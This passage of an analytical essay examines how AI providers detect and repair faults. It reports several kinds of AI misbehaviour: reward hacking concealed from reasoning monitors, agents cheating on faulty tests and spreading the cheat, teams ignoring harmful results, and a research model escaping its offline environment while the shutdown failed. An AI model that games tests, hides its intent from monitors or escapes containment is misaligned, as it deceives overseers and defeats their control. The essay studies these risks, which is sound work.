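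An average can hide a fault like the misrouting, just as it can hide a general assistant's medical errors. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad, but 15% are bad when they come from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall share of bad answers would rise only to 5.08%, a change too small to detect in a sample of 10,000 graded answers. At the peak, with 16% of requests misrouted, the share would reach 6.6%, which a sample of that size would reveal.

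### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, Anthropic published another report with the same structure, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It attributes the quality problems to three changes made in March and April 2026, none of which altered the underlying models.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results and much faster answers, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the drop in quality. Users soon complained. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, so it restored the higher level on April 7.

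Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. On March 26 Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning was cleared again at every later step. Claude kept working with less and less of this record, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices. The bug also made sessions use up customers' usage limits faster, which seemed to be a separate problem.

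The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and internal use by Anthropic staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Engineers took over a week to find the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not find it.

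The last change, on April 16, was an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

A small drop in a model's pass rate is hard to detect. Suppose a model passes 70% of 500 coding tasks. Two versions of equal quality, each given a different 500 tasks, would typically differ by about three percentage points by chance. Engineers would need about 3,700 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point drop. They would need fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks, because differences in difficulty would cancel out.

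One user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 actions and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim in her analysis, but it describes matching symptoms. Other users were angry at what they saw as weeks of dismissal, and Fortune (2026) reports that several canceled their subscriptions. Rajesh Jethwa, a software consultant quoted by LeadDev, noted that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

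Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is consistent with what happened to the models themselves. But when Anthropic changed the settings on March 4, it knowingly accepted slightly weaker answers in exchange for speed. Users who get worse answers have little reason to care whether the model or its settings caused them.

### Minutes for outages, weeks for quality

The times in this table run from the start of each fault, except that the outage's repair time runs from the first customer errors:

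| Fault | Affected | Why tests missed it | First sign | Time to detection | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI outage, 2024 | All services | Test cluster too small | Automatic alert | Minutes, before customers saw errors | 4 hours 22 minutes |
| Flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | ChatGPT users of GPT-4o | No test for flattery | User feedback and monitoring | 3 days | 5 days |
| Grok's old instructions, 2025 | Public replies on X | Unknown | Unknown | Under 16 hours | Replies paused after 16 hours |
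| Claude misrouting, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later 16% | Tests too noisy | User complaints | About 3 weeks | 30 days |
| Claude's stray characters, 2025 | Some requests to three models | No check for odd characters | Unclear | Up to 8 days | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model |
| Claude's word-choice bug, 2025 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5 and probably other models | Appeared only in some configurations | User reports, for one model | Up to 17 days | 9 to 17 days |
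| Claude Code's lower effort, 2026 | Users who kept the default | Loss looked slight | User complaints | Complaints began soon after | 34 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 | Sessions idle for over an hour | Rare state, hidden by experiments | User complaints | Over a week to find the cause | 15 days |
| Claude Code's word limits, 2026 | Users of three models | Tests too narrow | Broader tests | 4 days | 4 days |

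Providers find outages quickly. In June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began failing at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic posted its first public notice six minutes later (*Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). The delay was seven minutes for outages in April (*Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API*, 2026) and September (*Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026). Repairs can be just as fast. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a fix six minutes after the first notice.

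In a sample of 25 Claude incidents between April and November 2026 for which Anthropic gave a start time, the median delay before the first notice was 17 minutes. Engineers probably knew sooner, since someone has to write the notice. The three longest delays ranged from about two to seven hours. The longest was for a fault that mainly stopped new users from signing up to the iPhone app with an Apple account, so an outage that affects few people can go unannounced for hours.

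The quality faults lasted from 16 hours to 34 days. Those in Grok and the flattering GPT-4o were among the shortest because anyone could recognize the change in a single conversation. The longer ones were intermittent or subtle, but their small size only partly explains the delay. The fault that misrouted 0.8% of requests went uninvestigated for about three weeks because it produced poor answers instead of errors. If those requests had returned error codes, they would have used the error budget of a 99.9% target at eight times the sustainable rate, and Google's suggested alerts would have paged an engineer in about four and a half hours.

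Users were the first to report the problem in most of the slow cases, although Anthropic's own tests found the harmful word limits. Providers choose which faults to publish, so these cases cannot show how long a typical quality fault lasts.

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products and did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API), so tests of the API alone would have passed. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly, slow its releases, and have more staff use the same version as customers.

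### Availability in 2026

The main AI services also fail more often than established cloud services usually promise. The September figures here are the ones Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* took from the providers' status pages on September 4, 2026. The earlier ones come from the status pages of OpenAI (2026), for December to March, and Anthropic (2026), for the 90 days to June 10:

| Service | Earlier figure | 90 days to early September | Hours lost in those 90 days |
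|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's APIs | 99.99% | 99.94% | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | 99.91% | 99.64% | 7.8 |
| Claude API | 99.17% | 99.5% | 10.8 |
| claude.ai | 98.82% | 99.4% | 13.0 |

A 99.9% availability target, common for office software, allows 2.2 hours of downtime in 90 days. OpenAI's APIs met this target in September, while ChatGPT used 3.6 times the allowance and claude.ai used six times. The Claude API's availability was about 99.05% in the 90 days to late April, which Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls substandard for business use.

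Anthropic's figures improved over the summer as OpenAI's fell. *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026), by the status-page monitoring company Pingoru, lists 44 incidents for Claude's website in July and nine in September. These counts depend on what a provider decides to log, and OpenAI averages its percentages over all its models and types of customer, so small differences between companies mean little. The weeks in which Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning would not have lowered Anthropic's percentages.

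An outage does more harm when a model is working unsupervised. According to Anthropic's status page (2026), a failure across several of the company's products on November 13, 2026, made some scheduled tasks run more than two hours late and kept others from running at all. Someone who scheduled a task overnight may not find out until morning that it never ran.

### Why AI services are hard to run

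Large models run on specialized chips called accelerators, which are expensive and scarce. A company that serves web pages can afford to keep servers idle in case others fail, but an AI provider that keeps accelerators idle gives up computing it could sell or use for training. Providers therefore also have a strong reason to save computing wherever they can. Of the six Anthropic faults in the table, all but the misrouting involved an attempt to save time or computing. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in its reports contradicts this. The attempts caused trouble through bugs and misjudged trade-offs. After the word-choice bug, Anthropic gave up the shortcut and accepted slightly slower processing.

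Growth adds to the shortage. By July 2026, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, and 10 million for its agent products, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). The article also reports about 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in nine months. Growth also takes systems past the sizes engineers have tested, as OpenAI found in 2024 when its monitoring program failed only on the largest clusters.

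Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, to get enough capacity in enough places. Its engineers have to check each change on all three, and two of the 2025 bugs appeared only on Google's. Providers also keep older models running alongside new ones. An outage on September 3, 2026, affected seven Claude models. If each ran on all three kinds of chip, there would be 21 combinations of model and chip. If a change had an independent 1% chance of causing trouble in each combination, it would have a 19% chance of causing trouble in at least one.

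Frequent releases also make faults harder to trace. Anthropic wrote the word limits for Opus 4.7, which was verbose, and released them on the same day as that model, but the limits also made two older models worse. A user whose results got worse that day could reasonably have blamed the new model.

### Correcting a fault for everyone

Every fault in the table ended, most through changes on the provider's own computers. OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's flattery overnight by editing one set of instructions, and users didn't have to install anything. After CrowdStrike distributed a faulty file, by contrast, people had to repair many computers by hand.

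Some corrections took longer to reach everyone. Anthropic first deployed a fix for the misrouting on September 4, 2025, but didn't finish rolling it out to its own service and Google's cloud until September 16. It was still updating Amazon's cloud when it published its report the next day. Claude Code partly runs on customers' computers, so the fix for the lost reasoning came in a new version of the program. Code that Claude had written without its earlier reasoning stayed in customers' projects after the fix, and some people may have acted on flattering advice before OpenAI withdrew the version that gave it.

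Engineers ended each of these problems by restoring or repairing an earlier model, setting or program that had worked. They would have had no good version to return to if every earlier one had contained the fault, as could happen with an unnoticed training error. The reports describe no model that hid a fault during testing or tried to prevent its own replacement. The closest any of these cases came to a loss of control was OpenAI's 2024 outage, when an overloaded program accidentally locked engineers out but did nothing to counter their attempts to get back in. They knew what to remove by 3:16 p.m. and recovered the first cluster 80 minutes later.

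## Deciding whether a cloud-served AI system may be allowed to fail

OpenAI and Anthropic could accept those faults and learn from them because each did limited harm. Whether a company can run an AI system this way depends on what harm a failure could do and how much time people would have to respond, so the approach can suit one use of a model and not another.

### Five conditions for living with failure

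Internet companies have been able to live with failure because their services mostly met five conditions:

1. Each loss is bounded, so users and the company can absorb the worst failure that could plausibly happen.
2. Someone notices a failure quickly.
3. Failures are partly independent, so one fault does not reach every user, copy and backup together.
4. Engineers can stop or revert the service in time, meaning before most of the harm is done.
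5. Small failures teach engineers about large ones, because both have the same causes.

If each loss is small, a service can fail to meet one of the other conditions and only become less reliable. In October 2025, for example, Amazon's spare copies failed together, which was expensive for many customers, but Amazon repaired the fault and continued operating.

If a single loss could be catastrophic, engineers must always stop the system in time. Suppose a harmful action takes 10 minutes to complete. A company that detects it after 15 minutes and stops the system 35 seconds later has acted too late, and a faster off switch would not help.

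A low failure rate is also less reassuring when a failure could cause a loss nobody could recover from. Suppose ten companies each run a system with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a loss each year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%.

### The case for tolerance

The provider of a cloud-served model can correct or stop it for all users at once, while a carmaker that discovers a faulty brake has to find the affected cars before it can repair them.

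OpenAI has long argued that developers should release AI gradually and learn from each step, a policy it calls iterative deployment. It released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages during 2019. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) applies the same argument to internal use. Employees tried a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better.

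OpenAI added a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of steps in a long task and can pause the work, because each step could look acceptable even when the sequence did not. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI had tested those safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But because its engineers had built the safeguards in response to failures like these, the replay is good evidence against a repeat but only weak evidence about new kinds of failure.

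The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is "normal" in the sense that it resembles electricity or the internet. Perrow uses the word differently. They expect AI to spread through high-stakes work over decades because organizations, laws and habits change slowly, which would leave time to find and correct problems.

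Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience (preparing to absorb harm) over trying to prevent every misuse or accident by restricting who can have AI. Better defenses against hacking, for example, help whether the attacker is a person or a program. The two also warn that restrictions could leave a few companies in control of AI, and those companies' failures would then affect everyone. The outages at Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft give that warning some support.

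The argument from slow adoption is strongest for AI products that other organizations have to adopt. It is weaker for a model inside the company that built it, where employees can start using it the same day. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not limit what such a model could do.

### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject this approach for AI that surpasses people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they accept that engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but argue that this will stop working when it matters most.

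A system much more capable than people might have acquired goals in training that its developers did not intend, and might prevent them from correcting it. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to stop them. The methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough, because if they fail, people may not survive to write a postmortem. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

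Whether an AI system may be allowed to fail depends largely on whether weaker models fail in similar ways to stronger ones. If they do, and abilities grow in small steps, developers can correct each model in time to learn something about the next. But if new abilities bring new kinds of failure, experience with the old kinds can mislead developers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) concedes part of this point, saying that "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability makes it hard to argue for an AI system's safety as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

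The argument also assumes that one system could defeat every obstacle at once, including its monitors, other AI systems and limits on its access to money and machines. Nobody has observed this. In 2026, companies found and stopped the models that exceeded their instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they would expect the same before the first uncontrollable system, so the year's evidence does not show which view is right.

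Even without superhuman AI, central control ends if someone steals a model's weights and runs them elsewhere, because the developer cannot switch off other people's computers.

Stopping a model also becomes more expensive as people depend on it more. Suppose a one-day stop would cost $50 million, and a suspected fault would do $1 billion of harm if it were real. On money alone, stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 5%. If heavier reliance raised the cost of the stop to $500 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Managers would then wait for much stronger evidence, and the fault could do more harm while they waited.

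A model may also behave differently when someone tests it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model using a monitor of its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed its intent. A developer who relied on that monitor would have seen apparent progress.

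### Three uses compared

The conditions give quite different results for an assistant that helps people write, an agent that can change a live service, and a developer's most capable model at work inside the company:

| Condition | Writing assistant | Coding agent with production access | Frontier model inside its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss is bounded | Met | Unmet, unless permissions and backups limit it | Unknown |
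| Someone notices quickly | Met for outages, unmet for poor answers | Unmet for subtle faults | Unknown |
| Failures are partly independent | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet between copies, unknown between model and monitor |
| Engineers can stop it in time | Met | Met for the agent, unmet for actions it cannot undo | Unmet in September 2026, unknown since |
| Small failures teach about large ones | Met | Unknown | Unknown |

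Not knowing whether a condition is met matters less when the possible loss is small, because the company can find out by trying. If the loss could be catastrophic, the only conclusive test may be the catastrophe itself, so a cautious company has to assume the condition is not met.

### A writing assistant

When a model drafts a letter, a person usually reads it before sending it. A bad draft wastes a few minutes, and during an outage the person has to write the letter without the model. In late November 2026, OpenAI's status page listed ChatGPT's availability as 99.26%. At that rate, it would be unavailable for about five hours in a 30-day month. That is poor by the standards of office software, but most people could put up with it.

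The assistant does not meet the condition of independence, because a bad update reaches everyone who uses that version. If 100 million people each lose two minutes to it, they lose over three million hours in total. Poor answers can also go unnoticed for weeks, as they did at Anthropic. These are good reasons to release updates in stages and to grade samples of the answers, but they don't justify forbidding failure, because the provider can restore the earlier model and most users can redo their work.

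This judgment applies to writing letters, not to everything people do with the product. Someone who asks it how much medicine to give a child may act on the answer immediately. A stricter objective for medical questions helps only if the provider can recognize which questions are medical.

### A coding agent with production access

A coding agent has production access if it can change a live service itself instead of only proposing changes. How much it can destroy then depends mostly on its permissions and the available backups. A company can limit the loss by preventing the agent from permanently deleting data, making payments or messaging outsiders, because a rollback cannot undo these actions.

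Subtle damage can still go unnoticed for weeks, and even rare errors add up in that time. Errors can also spread between agents that read one another's work. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could pass this test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

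In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 were always honest, which left 191 free to choose. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose in three rounds from 11% to 30%, or about 57 of the 191 agents. If each had cheated independently at the 2% rate, about four would have cheated.

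The figures for neighbors alone do not prove that agents copied one another, since agents near a cheater might differ in other ways. Vaid's experiments with small teams are better evidence because they controlled what each agent saw. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. Other agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected example, so a company might do better to remove rejected work from the shared record.

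Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, warnings were much less effective, and 82% of agents cheated despite receiving one.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so cheating does not inevitably spread among AI agents.

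The experimental results are also mixed on whether small failures predict larger ones. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting each task with a fresh agent therefore seems sensible, but a manager could not use cheating on one task to predict what a team would do on the next.

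A team can also fail without any member copying a bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

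The researchers had made these goals incompatible, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives. The test group had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program sent the other 73 home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445.

Teams of agents usually chose worse than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the programs written by teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than those written by an agent working alone, or 16 to 17 more missed cases out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on another. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from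 tests of the same team on different work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they did see harmful results, they more often ignored them, explained them away or left them to someone else. Users often want an agent to keep to its assigned task, but in these teams no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

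Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for them, with the ability to change any file. This brought the teams' results back to about the level of a single agent, though a single agent's results are only as safe as its judgment.

A company can reasonably let coding agents make changes that it can detect and reverse. Adding agents to check the work does not justify giving the coding agents more dangerous powers, because the checkers may copy the same mistake or assume someone else has dealt with it.

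### A frontier model inside its developer

AI companies use their most capable models internally to write code and do research before customers see them. These models may have access to company systems, and they have passed fewer tests than released ones. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how hard it can be to stop one in time.

On September 20, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the same duration.

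OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to pause again. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

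The pauses show that a developer can stop its own work despite the expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the tighter security the company introduced that summer brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The pauses also show that OpenAI's earlier safeguards had not been enough, since the September failure came after the company had used a two-week pause in some training to strengthen them.

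OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the safeguards the company has adopted for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarizes them. Models now train without live internet access, and each must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, the system automatically pauses the model's work.

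OpenAI's central system, Control Room, can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. A monitor sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. This can take up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. Control Room does not cover public services, which OpenAI says it can take down in other ways.

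According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, if the Control Room program breaks, models in the research jobs it covers stop producing output. Amazon makes the opposite choice for its servers, which keep running when their management software fails. OpenAI's choice suits research, where an unnecessary halt only wastes time and money, but it would be harder to accept for a service that a hospital depended on. OpenAI's choice also makes many separate jobs depend on one program, so a fault there could stop all of them at once.

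The 35 seconds cover only the last step. If the system had worked as intended on September 20, an automatic halt as soon as the alert came would have ended the run within about 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. Most of those 16 minutes would have been spent detecting the problem. A response that relies on people can take longer. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding signs of trouble. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work.

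OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it watches, so a company under pressure to save computing has a reason to monitor less. Nobody has published how many incidents OpenAI's monitors miss. The monitors also use AI models, and nobody outside the company can tell how often a monitor and the model it watches would fail together.

The possible loss also has no known upper limit. The harm appears to have been limited in the cases OpenAI has disclosed, but a more capable model might steal data, attack other organizations or interfere with the training of its successor, and halting its output would not undo any of that.

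Industries that face losses of this kind do more of their work before a system runs. Peter Dahl, a former defense contractor whom Google interviewed, said a new system commonly took a year to design and three weeks to program. Nuclear plants have safety systems that shut down the reactor, and a physical barrier around it in case those systems fail. Chemical manufacturers investigate near misses as closely as accidents.

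The nearest equivalent for AI is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI issued guidelines on September 28, three days before the training pause ended. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. It described full safety cases as a goal it was still working towards.
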